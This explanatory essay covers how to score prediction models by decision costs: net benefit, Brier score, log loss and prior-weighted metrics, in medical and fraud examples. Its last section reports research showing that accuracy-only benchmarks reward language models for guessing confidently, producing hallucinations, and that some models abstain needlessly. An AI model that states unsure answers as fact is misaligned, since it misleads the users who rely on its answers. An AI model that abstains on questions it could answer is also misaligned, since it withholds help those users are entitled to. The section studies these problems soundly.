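*Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief* tested its model on 42 patients with organophosphate poisoning. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.254 (95% confidence interval 0.127 to 0.384), compared with 0.233 for treating everybody. The paper reports this difference as 19 fewer unnecessary interventions per 100 patients. But for the 42 patients tested, the gain is about eight fewer unnecessary interventions, equivalent to 0.9 of a true positive.

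Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg think confidence intervals are mainly useful for deciding whether to do more research, not for choosing between the available options. They give the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two buses. If past trips averaged 30 minutes on one route and 35 on the other, with similar variation, they say the traveller should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly disagrees, at least about what to publish, and advises showing the uncertainty on the decision curve.

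The bus argument is sound when the options are equally easy to adopt and have been tested equally fairly. A new prediction model usually meets neither condition. A hospital has to install it and train people to use it, and its developers may have tuned it on the same patients they used to draw the curve. *Stratified Analysis of Patients Within the PSA Gray Zone (4–10 ng/mL)* reports a prostate cancer model with a net benefit of 0.082 at a 20% threshold in its training data, but only limited net benefit in 63 other patients. The paper attributes this to the small sample, though overfitting would produce the same pattern. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) found in simulations that the best correction for overfitting was repeated tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine tenths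 of the data and tests it on the rest.

If a study gives an interval, it should be for the difference between the model and the better default. The poisoning study's interval is wide partly because 42 patients are too few to estimate precisely how common the outcome is, and that uncertainty also affects the score for treating everybody.

### Capacity and the cost of running the model

Decision curves assume that a user can act on every case above the threshold. *Predicting the risk of pancreatic cancer in adults with new-onset diabetes* compares its model with a policy of testing everybody, but notes that hospitals couldn't provide fast-track abdominal scans for everyone newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. It therefore also reports what a limited number of scans would find. The 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk included 12.5% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, and the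 top 10% included 44%.

The threshold normally sets both the cut-off for acting and the exchange rate between true and false positives. When capacity is the limit, the number of available places sets the cut-off instead, while the harms and benefits still set the exchange rate. P's small lead over Q at 5%, for example, depends on having room for 2,000 reviews, and a team that can do only 100 is better off with Q.

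The basic formula also omits any cost or harm of using the model. Vickers and Elkin's original paper accounts for this by subtracting a "test harm" from net benefit. To estimate it, a doctor decides the maximum number of patients they would test with a perfect test to find one case, then divides 1 by that number. Suppose B needs an outside data service that costs $1 per transaction. Catching a fraud is worth $190, so the company would pay for up to 190 perfect checks at that price to find one, and the test harm is 1/190. Subtracting this from B's net benefit leaves 0.0063, below A's 0.0079. In dollars, B now earns $12,000 and A still earns $15,000. The models tie when the service costs 70 cents per transaction.

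In medicine, the main burden of using a prediction model is often an additional blood test or scan. Piovani and colleagues describe a model by Perry and colleagues that predicts metabolic syndrome in young people with psychosis. Because some clinics lack the blood results it needs, Perry's team also built a version without them. The simpler version was less well calibrated, but its decision curve was similar, so a clinic without the blood results would lose little by using it.

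### Test data and the place of use

Like precision, net benefit depends on the base rate, so a test set with an artificial mix of cases gives the wrong figure.

When a disease is rare and a test is expensive, medical researchers often save money by testing everyone who became ill but only a sample of those who didn't, which makes the disease more common in the study than in the population. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) examined the consequences in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, using a breast cancer model and a population study in Rotterdam. The full population had 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted, but samples of this kind had 18.38 times as many, which would make the model look useless. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of being in the sample brought the ratio back to 1.68 and also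 corrected the decision curve.

This works because the researchers knew which population the sample came from. If they know only the base rate where doctors will use the model, they can put it into the formula along with the model's recall and false alarm rate. Neither correction helps if another hospital's patients differ in ways that change how well the model works. In that case, the researchers need to test the model on those patients.

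### Current guidance

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their guidance for STRATOS, an international group that advises on statistical methods. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in the *Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. They assess 32 measures by two criteria. The correct probabilities should get the best expected score on a measure, and the measure should either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and F1 is the only one that meets neither.

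The ADNEX model shows why they insist on the first criterion. Recalibrating it made its probabilities more accurate but its classification accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold markedly worse. A developer who relied on those two measures would have rejected the recalibrated model.

They recommend that every study of a medical prediction model report four things:

- AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
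- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome

They want confidence intervals wherever possible, except for clinical utility, where they note that using them is under debate. According to Hoessly, recent reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models, also recommend or at least mention decision curves. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* advises hospitals to consider staff time, workflow and unintended consequences alongside net benefit.

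*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* finds that few studies of machine learning models in cardiac surgery include a decision curve. One that did, using a large national database, found that machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score. The review concludes that, for most of the published models in the field, there is no evidence that using them would lead to better decisions.

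## Scoring rules that average over many payoffs

A decision curve shows how useful a model is at each threshold, but someone who has to rank twenty models usually wants one number for each. If the costs are unknown or differ between users, that number can be the model's average regret over many cost ratios. Two long-established scores for probabilities, the Brier score and log loss, are such averages and differ only in how much weight they give each cost ratio.

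### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A payment with a predicted 10% chance of fraud has a squared error of 0.81 if it is fraudulent and 0.01 if it is legitimate.

Suppose many companies use the same prediction, and their cost ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As before, a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. If the payment is fraudulent, every company with c below p reviews it and has no regret. The companies with c above p leave it alone, and each has a regret of 1 − c. The average over all companies is

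∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

If the payment is honest, the companies with c below p review it for nothing, and each has a regret of c:

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

Either way, the result is half of (p − y)², so

Brier score = 2 × average regret

Flores and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. When Flores and colleagues state the result, they leave out the factor of 2, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. The omission doesn't change which model scores better, but converting a Brier score into money without the 2 would give twice the true regret.

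The calibrated version of model P forecasts a 10% chance of fraud for 2,000 payments and zero for the rest, which gives it a Brier score of 0.0180. The calibrated version of model Q forecasts 100% for 100 frauds and about 1% for the rest, and scores 0.0099. Both scores are small because fraud is rare, and even a constant forecast of 2% would score 0.0196. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) recommends comparing models with such a baseline, and only within one population, because the score depends on how common the outcome is. P's score is 8% better than the baseline's, and Q's is about 50% better.

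Yet the payment company, which pays $10 for a review, earns $1,000 more with P. Nine tenths of P's Brier score comes from cost ratios above 10%, where a review would cost more than $20 and P flags nothing, so that part of the score is irrelevant to this company.

The Brier score can also change little when an error matters a great deal to one user. If P stated 4% instead of 10%, the error would cost a company with a 5% threshold $20,000, but P's Brier score would rise by only 4%, to 0.0187. The rise is small because the error changes decisions only for users with cost ratios between 4% and 10%, who make up 6% of the assumed population.

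The averaging also explains why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. At any single cost ratio, a forecaster minimises the user's expected regret by stating the probability they believe. The same is therefore true of any average over cost ratios. Conversely, *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* notes that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted average of regret.

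### Log loss

Log loss is −ln p if the outcome occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is the average that results from giving each cost ratio a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). For a fraudulent payment, the 1 − c in the regret cancels:

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p

By symmetry, the calculation for an honest payment gives −ln(1 − p). The weight is 4 at a cost ratio of 50%, about 11 at 10% and about 101 at 1%, so log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds. Users for whom a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm get the same total weight as those for whom it is 1 to 10 times as bad.

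The company's cost ratio is low, so log loss describes its situation somewhat better than the Brier score does. Cost ratios above 10% account for 71% of P's log loss, compared with 90% of its Brier score. Q is still ahead, but by less (0.056 against 0.065).

P gives 8,000 payments a zero probability of fraud. A single fraud among them would make P's log loss infinite because of the heavy weights, but would barely change its Brier score. Flores and colleagues consider this sensitivity useful when one kind of error is rare but extremely costly. It is less useful to a company that can lose at most $200 on a payment.

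### Regret and net benefit

Net benefit and regret contain the same information at any one threshold. True positives are the positive cases minus the false negatives, and substituting this into the formula for net benefit gives

NB(c) = π − R(c)/(1 − c)

where π is the base rate and R(c) is regret with costs that add up to 1. For model A at a 5% threshold, R is 0.0115, so net benefit is 0.02 − 0.0115/0.95 = 0.0079, as before. The two measures therefore always rank models in the same order at a single threshold.

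Average regret and average net benefit can differ because dividing by 1 − c changes the weights. Averaging regret treats the $200 loss from a missed fraud as fixed and lets the price of a review vary. Averaging net benefit treats the net gain from catching a fraud as fixed, although that gain shrinks as reviews become more expensive. Flores and colleagues prefer to average regret for this reason. In prostate cancer screening, for example, patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about the harm of treatment's side effects. The net value of treating a cancer then differs between patients, while the harm of missing one stays the same.

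A plain average requires a missed case to do the same harm to every user. If one bank's typical fraud is ten times as large as another's, the average still counts the two banks equally, even though the first loses far more when it misses a typical fraud.

The identity also implies that both scores are areas on a decision curve plot. With the threshold on a logarithmic axis, log loss is the area between a model's curve and the flat line for a perfect model. The Brier score is the same kind of area on an axis that spaces low thresholds more widely than high ones.

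### A dispute about cancer surgery

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, gave examples in which they thought the Brier score ranked medical tests in the wrong order. In one, a surgeon must decide whether to remove lymph nodes near a tumour. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, while leaving cancer behind leads to a recurrence, so it is appropriate to operate at a low probability of spread, such as 5%. One test has a sensitivity (recall) of 95% but correctly clears only 50% of the patients without cancer in their nodes. The other has a sensitivity of 50% and correctly clears 95% of those patients.

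The table gives their results, along with a version of the Brier score that Flores and colleagues later calculated for thresholds from 5% to 20%. Higher is better for net benefit, and lower is better for the other two columns.

| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Brier score, 5–20% only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.12 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.18 |
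| Operate on everybody | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.20 |
| Operate on nobody | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |

Under the ordinary Brier score, operating on nobody is twice as good as using the sensitive test. Assel and colleagues found a similar pattern in published data on Zika virus, where a rule that detected 81% of infections had a much worse Brier score than one that detected 29% but raised few false alarms.

The problem arises partly because a test result isn't a probability. If a positive result is entered as 100% and a negative result as 0%, each mistake adds 1 to the total, so the Brier score equals the error rate and the example only shows the problem with accuracy again. Assel and colleagues also tried a fairer version, in which each result stands for the observed rate of cancer among patients who got it. The gap shrank, but the specific test still had the better score, 0.117 against 0.139.

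They blame the score's dependence on prevalence, the medical term for the base rate. This isn't quite right, because the net benefit ranking depends on prevalence too. At a 5% threshold, the specific test has the higher net benefit if fewer than 5% of patients have cancer in their nodes. It has the lower error rate if fewer than half do. Only the net benefit ranking changes at a prevalence that reflects the harms of the operation.

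Flores and colleagues trace the problem to averaging. The Brier score gives most of its weight to thresholds that no surgeon would consider for this operation. They accept that objection to the full score, but think the remedy is to average over fewer thresholds rather than give up averaging. In the last column of the table, the sensitive test is best and operating on nobody is worst, as at the 5% threshold. The specific test moves ahead of operating on everybody because the range extends to 20%, where operating on everybody has no net benefit.

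Their reanalysis also covers four prediction models, but those results don't match the original. They give a model labelled "well calibrated" a worse Brier score (0.17) than one that understates risk (0.15), although the models order patients identically. Assel and colleagues got 0.139 and 0.154, the order that a proper scoring rule should produce. The figures for the two tests and the two default policies are easy to recalculate by hand, and they are correct.

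### Averaging over a plausible range

The bounded Brier score of Flores and colleagues assumes that cost ratios are spread evenly between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. If a prediction is below a, no user acts on it, so it might as well equal a. If it is above b, every user acts on it, so it might as well equal b. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Move every prediction outside the range to the nearest limit and calculate the Brier score.
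2. Do the same for perfect predictions, which are 0 or 1 before the move, and subtract the result.
3. Divide by 2(b − a) to get the average regret. (Their printed formula again omits the 2.)

The limits a and b are chosen by the same reasoning as the range of a decision curve. Below a, the action would do more harm than any realistic benefit could justify, and above b, nobody would require so much certainty before acting.

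Suppose a review could cost the company anything from $5 to $15, which means a cost ratio between 2.5% and 7.5%. P's average regret is then 0.0090 and Q's is 0.0095. If P stated 4% instead of 10%, its average regret would rise to 0.0150. This change would make the bounded score 66% worse and the ordinary Brier score 4% worse.

With this focus, the score no longer rewards accuracy outside the range. It is still proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes that the chance of fraud is 0.1% gets the same score for stating 2%. Log loss also has a bounded version, which spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds between the limits.

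Flores and colleagues tested both scores on the decision to take tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Experts disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it. An older standard is 1.66%, many papers use 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regression models, one with breast density and one without, and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained one XGBoost version with an internal decision threshold of 2%.

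| Measure | Logistic, no density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost set to 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66–3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66–3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is clearly the worst on the two ordinary scores and the best on the two bounded ones, where its regret is 18% to 20% lower. So a developer who chose a model by its Brier score would have rejected the one that does best at the thresholds doctors use for this drug.

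Still, the modified model is suitable only for this decision. Its Brier score rose by roughly as much as errors of 12 percentage points would cause, so a doctor shouldn't quote its probabilities to a patient or use them to decide about surgery. The comparison also omits the two default policies, giving the drug to everybody and giving it to nobody. A constant forecast would get a Brier score of 0.0263 if the base rate were about 2.7%, so the true base rate is probably close to that and within the range. Either default policy would then be a serious alternative to all four models.

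### Metrics that match a decision

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* asks more generally which metrics can stand in for a payoff. It starts with a family of decisions, such as all yes-or-no decisions with cost ratios between 0 and 1. A metric is decision-aligned with that family if there are weights on the decisions for which the metric always ranks predictions as their weighted average payoff does, including ties. In symbols, a metric M on which lower is better must satisfy

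h(M(f, y)) = −∫ U_θ(f, y) w(θ) dθ

for all predictions f and outcomes y. Here U_θ is the payoff in decision θ, w(θ) is the weight on that decision, and h is a strictly increasing function, which may differ from one set of outcomes to another. The paper calls the weights a prior, because they describe what someone believes about the decision before knowing it.

Calibration error cannot be written as an average of payoffs over different cost ratios when each case is a separate yes-or-no decision, whatever the weights. Suppose 100 payments are in the same bin, 5 of them are fraudulent, and a model raises its estimate for one payment from 4% to 6%. If the bin's average estimate was 5% before the change, calibration error gets worse. If the average was 4.9%, it gets better. The change in payoff is the same either way, because it doesn't depend on the estimates for the other 99 payments. The company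 now reviews this payment, and gains $190 if it is fraudulent or loses $10 if it is honest. Averaging over cost ratios doesn't remove the difference, since the result is still a sum of separate payoffs for each case. The same argument rules out two measures that rank cases by the model's uncertainty and check whether its mistakes are among the least certain.

Accuracy, the Brier score and log loss pass the test, but the paper calls the priors they imply "pathological". Accuracy puts all its weight on a cost ratio of one half. The Brier score weights every cost ratio equally, which the paper describes as uninformative. Log loss puts unlimited weight on cost ratios close to 0 and 1, where one kind of error does almost no harm and a user hardly needs a model.

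The word is too strong for log loss. When a false alarm does almost no harm, its regret is tiny, which mostly offsets the large weight. For P, cost ratios below 1% contribute less than 3% of the total log loss. Extreme cost ratios dominate only when a model is almost certain and wrong. The objection to accuracy is much harder to answer, and the objection to the Brier score depends on how much the evaluator knows about the users.

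### Tests of prior-weighted metrics

As a replacement, *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* proposes openly choosing a family of payoffs and a prior over it, then using the average payoff as the metric. For yes-or-no decisions, the default prior is a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at a cost ratio of 10%. The middle 90% of its weight covers cost ratios from 3.3% to 36.4%, meaning a miss is 1.7 to 29 times as costly as a false alarm. The metric resembles Hand's H-measure, except that it applies users' thresholds to the model's own probabilities, so a miscalibrated model scores worse.

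In the main experiment, the researchers trained ten kinds of classifier on five public datasets and drew cost ratios at random from the default prior. They used Kendall's τ to compare each metric's ranking of the classifiers with their ranking by payoff. τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. At 0.8, two rankings without ties put 90% of pairs in the same order. The table shows the range of median results across the five datasets.

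| Metric | Agreement with payoff (Kendall's τ) |
| --- | --- |
| Prior-weighted metric | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Log loss | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.24 to 0.71 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.16 to 0.61 |

The prior-weighted metric was best on every dataset, leading log loss by 0.07 to 0.15. But it had an advantage because the researchers drew the test costs from the prior built into the metric, so they repeated the experiment with costs from other distributions. Costs that peaked at 20% made no difference, and costs that peaked at 50% or 90% reduced the agreement only slightly. Accuracy did well when costs peaked at 50%, as expected from its implied prior. In a separate experiment with more than two classes, the Brier score did about as well as the prior-weighted metric.

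Results were weaker for picking the top few cases from a list. A metric designed for that task had a τ of 1.00 on one dataset and 0.62 on another, but between −0.11 and 0.24 on the other three. The ordinary scores mostly had a τ below zero. The paper suggests that picking the top 1% was so easy on many datasets that the models hardly differed.

The researchers also tried a more realistic case, in which a Belgian wind farm sells its electricity a day ahead and can pay a penalty if it produces more or less than it sold. When a forecast is too uncertain, the farm may do better not to bid. Over December 2024, τ with the farm's profits was 0.16 for each of the two prior-weighted metrics, 0.09 for mean squared error, −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for calibration error. The researchers describe their metrics as the only ones with a stable positive relationship, but the 90% intervals for those metrics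 run from about −0.1 to 0.4, so one month of data from one wind farm can't distinguish them from a metric unrelated to profit.

### Searching for a diagnosis

All of these scores for yes-or-no decisions assume that users act on each possibility separately. But a doctor who suspects several conditions often tests for them one at a time and stops when a test is positive. In *Pandora's Regret*, Flores and colleagues derive a score for this kind of search.

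Suppose exactly one condition is present and every test is perfect. Testing for condition k before condition j costs c_k for certain, plus c_j if k is absent, so the expected cost is c_k + (1 − p_k)c_j. With the order reversed, it is c_j + (1 − p_j)c_k. The first is cheaper when

p_k/c_k > p_j/c_j

The doctor should therefore test first for the condition with the highest probability per dollar of testing. A condition with a 30% probability and a $75 test comes before one with a 50% probability and a $384 test.

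Log loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the condition the patient actually has. Suppose two models both give this condition 30%, but one gives 35% to each of two other conditions and the other gives them 60% and 10%. Their log loss is the same. If all tests cost the same, a doctor who tests for the most likely condition first will do two useless tests with the first model but only one with the second.

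The new score compares the true condition with each competitor. If r is the true condition's probability divided by the competitor's, the penalty is 3 − 2r when r is at most 1, and 1/r² when r is larger. The score is the average penalty divided by 3, which is 0.43 for the first model and 0.35 for the second. The formula follows from assuming that each test's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. With three conditions, the score is the expected spending on useless tests as a share of that maximum.

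In the simulation with 597 image models, log loss tracked total cost almost as closely as the new score did. Its τ was 0.84 for skin lesions and 0.88 for retinal scans, each 0.02 below the new score's. Models that give the true condition a high probability evidently tend to order the others sensibly too. When the researchers distorted the probabilities of the wrong conditions, the τ for skin lesions fell to 0.19 for log loss, compared with 0.75 for the new score. For retinal scans, the same distortion left them at 0.84 and 0.87. A hospital comparing ordinary models would therefore lose little by using log loss, unless it had reason to distrust the probabilities of the less likely conditions.

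### Choosing the range or prior

Each of these methods requires a judgement about which costs are plausible, and that judgement can change which model ranks higher. The table shows the average regret for P and Q, in dollars per 10,000 transactions, under five assumptions about the price of a review. A missed fraud costs $200 in all five.

| Assumed price of a review | Model P | Model Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
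| Exactly $10 | $18,000 | $19,000 |
| $5 to $15, evenly spread | $18,000 | $19,000 |
| $5 to $20, evenly spread | $22,500 | $18,750 |
| Beta(2, 10) prior | $28,600 | $16,600 |
| $0 to $200, evenly spread (Brier score) | $18,000 | $9,900 |

Raising the upper limit from $15 to $20 makes Q the better model. The Beta(2, 10) prior, which its designers offer as a sensible default, strongly favours Q because it puts only 11% of its weight on review prices at which P is better. A company that knows it pays $10 per review should not use this default.

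If the company is unsure what reviews will cost, the average is useful because it accounts for how much each mistake would cost. Choosing Q when reviews cost $10 loses $1,000 compared with P. Choosing P when they cost just under $20 loses about $18,000 compared with Q, so Q is the safer choice even for someone who thinks $10 is the most likely price.

An average over different users is harder to justify. If half of them pay $5 and half pay $20, any single model will be wrong for one group, and the developer may be able to offer both models. Averaging evenly between 1.66% and 3% is similarly hard to justify for the tamoxifen guidelines, because they give three thresholds, not an even spread. A hospital could instead calculate the regret at its own threshold.

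Flores and colleagues think an interval is easier to choose than a full distribution, because experts can often name the lowest and highest plausible costs but not how the weight should vary between them. However, an interval ignores any cost just outside its limits. A Beta distribution avoids this sharp cutoff, but few doctors could explain why they chose Beta(2, 10) over Beta(3, 19), which also peaks at 10%. Both groups of researchers recommend checking whether a different model comes out best under different assumptions, either by plotting regret against the threshold or by repeating the comparison with a shifted prior.

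As with decision curves, a developer can pick the range that flatters their model. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* acknowledges this danger and advises against tuning the prior on data. It recommends stating the prior, reporting results for at least two kinds of decision, and keeping the usual metrics alongside. Fixing the range before testing any model would be a stronger safeguard. The Brier score and log loss have one advantage here, because their weights are the same for everyone and no developer can adjust them to suit a model.

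## Grading AI answers when a wrong answer costs more than none

A fraud model gives the company a probability or a flag, and the company decides what to do about it. A language model usually gives no probability. When someone asks it a question, it either answers or says that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstaining. Answering is then the action, and the payoff depends on whether the answer is right:

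| | Best answer is right | Best answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | +1 | −L |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

L is the cost of a wrong answer, measured in right answers. The threshold rule from the fraud example applies here too, with p as the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering is worthwhile when

p > L / (1 + L)

Suppose a correct legal reference saves a lawyer ten minutes and a false one wastes thirty. L is then 3, and a reference saves the lawyer time on average only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

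### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. L is then zero, so the threshold is also zero, and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps to explain why models still produce plausible but false statements, or hallucinations. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by test scores, and a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains. OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a stranger's birthday. Guessing 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining always scores zero.

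Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors, but only a 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, which might include an abstention.

In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

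| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Accuracy is higher for o4-mini than for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers about 61 more questions in every hundred and gets fewer than five more right. The extra answers are useful only to someone who would act on an answer with an 8% chance of being right.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing is due to the tests, and OpenAI accepts in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The link is most direct when developers train a model on a benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every response without the right number scores zero, so a model gains nothing by abstaining.

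### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence target t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and state this rule in the question. Putting L = t/(1 − t) into the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 75%, but that penalty belongs to a target of 67%.)

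The average score over n questions is

right/n − wrong/n × t/(1 − t)

This is the net benefit formula, with right answers as true positives, wrong answers as false positives and t as the threshold. A model that never answers scores zero, as does treating nobody. Here, though, a case is positive if the model's own best answer is right, so the base rate is the accuracy the model would have if it answered everything. That rate varies from model to model, whereas in fraud detection the same payments are fraudulent whichever model the company uses.

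Penalties like this are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. They also list exams that deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a one-point question with four options, a blind guess scores zero on average if a wrong answer loses a third of a point.

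### Two models on 100 questions

Model X answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model Y answers 60, gets 52 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Target t | Penalty per error | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 52 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 44 |
| 75% | 3 | −60 | 28 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | −20 |

X has the higher accuracy. But at a target of 75%, X loses 120 points for its errors and Y loses 24, so Y scores far higher. X scores higher only when the target is below 20%, because it gives 40 more answers than Y and gets 8 more right, which is a fifth of the extra answers. At targets above 60%, X is worse than no model, since only 60% of its answers are right. The same is true of Y at targets above about 87%.

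X could even be the same model as Y, except that it guesses whenever Y abstains. In that case, X could match Y's score if the question stated the penalty and X abstained instead of guessing.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its scoring rule an "open rubric". They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple check against hallucination in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

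When the question didn't mention scoring, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. But when the researchers deducted a point for each error, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a check that makes the model more useful to anyone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

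When the question stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence for the check, because there the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. When the question gave no credit for abstaining, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini almost stopped doing so, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above the 20.2% of OpenAI's o4-mini. Its lower accuracy than o4-mini in the original test was therefore due to caution, not a lack of knowledge.

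### Results for 2026 models

Some benchmarks already deduct points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 point and the implied confidence target is 50%. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists the same measure as "effective reliability". In the AA-Omniscience prompt, models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

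When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus was 36% accurate but had the highest score, 4.8. In spring 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at 57% but ranked third by score, with 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26.

Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October 2026. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was not in the top three on that measure.

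The published figures also show how the two models would compare at other penalties. Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, the difference between its accuracy and its score. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% means that it gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Combined with its score of 54, this implies that about 59% of its responses were right and 5% were wrong. If neither model changed which questions it answered, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 under a 3-point penalty and Fable 5.1 roughly zero, and they would tie at a target of about 35%. Fable 5.1 is thus the better choice only for someone who can easily check a doubtful answer.

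### Objections to the penalty

The test designer must choose t, and the choice can affect which model wins. AA-Omniscience implies a target of 50%, while *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points per error, which implies a target of 80%. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They argue that the target can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the question states it, because a good model can then adapt. Testing at several targets, as they do in their experiment, is better because users can look up the result nearest to their own threshold.

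They also concede that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question, so a model might follow the rule in a test and still guess when unsure in ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* avoids this problem by leaving the penalty out of what the products are given, so it measures how they behave as sold.

Models may also be poor at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, and without the check, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. This is a good reason to doubt that an instruction alone will stop models from guessing. The penalty is still worth keeping, because overconfidence harms users whether or not a test measures it.

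Calibration error is not an adequate substitute. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, reports it alongside accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a calibration error of zero by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

A model can also avoid errors by answering too few questions. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model whose score was far from the top. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures unnecessary abstention directly. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and 6% of those it should have answered, and its overall reliability was higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.47 for Qwen3-8B.

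Jackson and colleagues describe a related limitation of their score: a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36 when the benchmark came out. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. However, the ranking is correct for a user whose threshold is 50%, because such a user would have gained only from the three models that gave more right answers than wrong ones.

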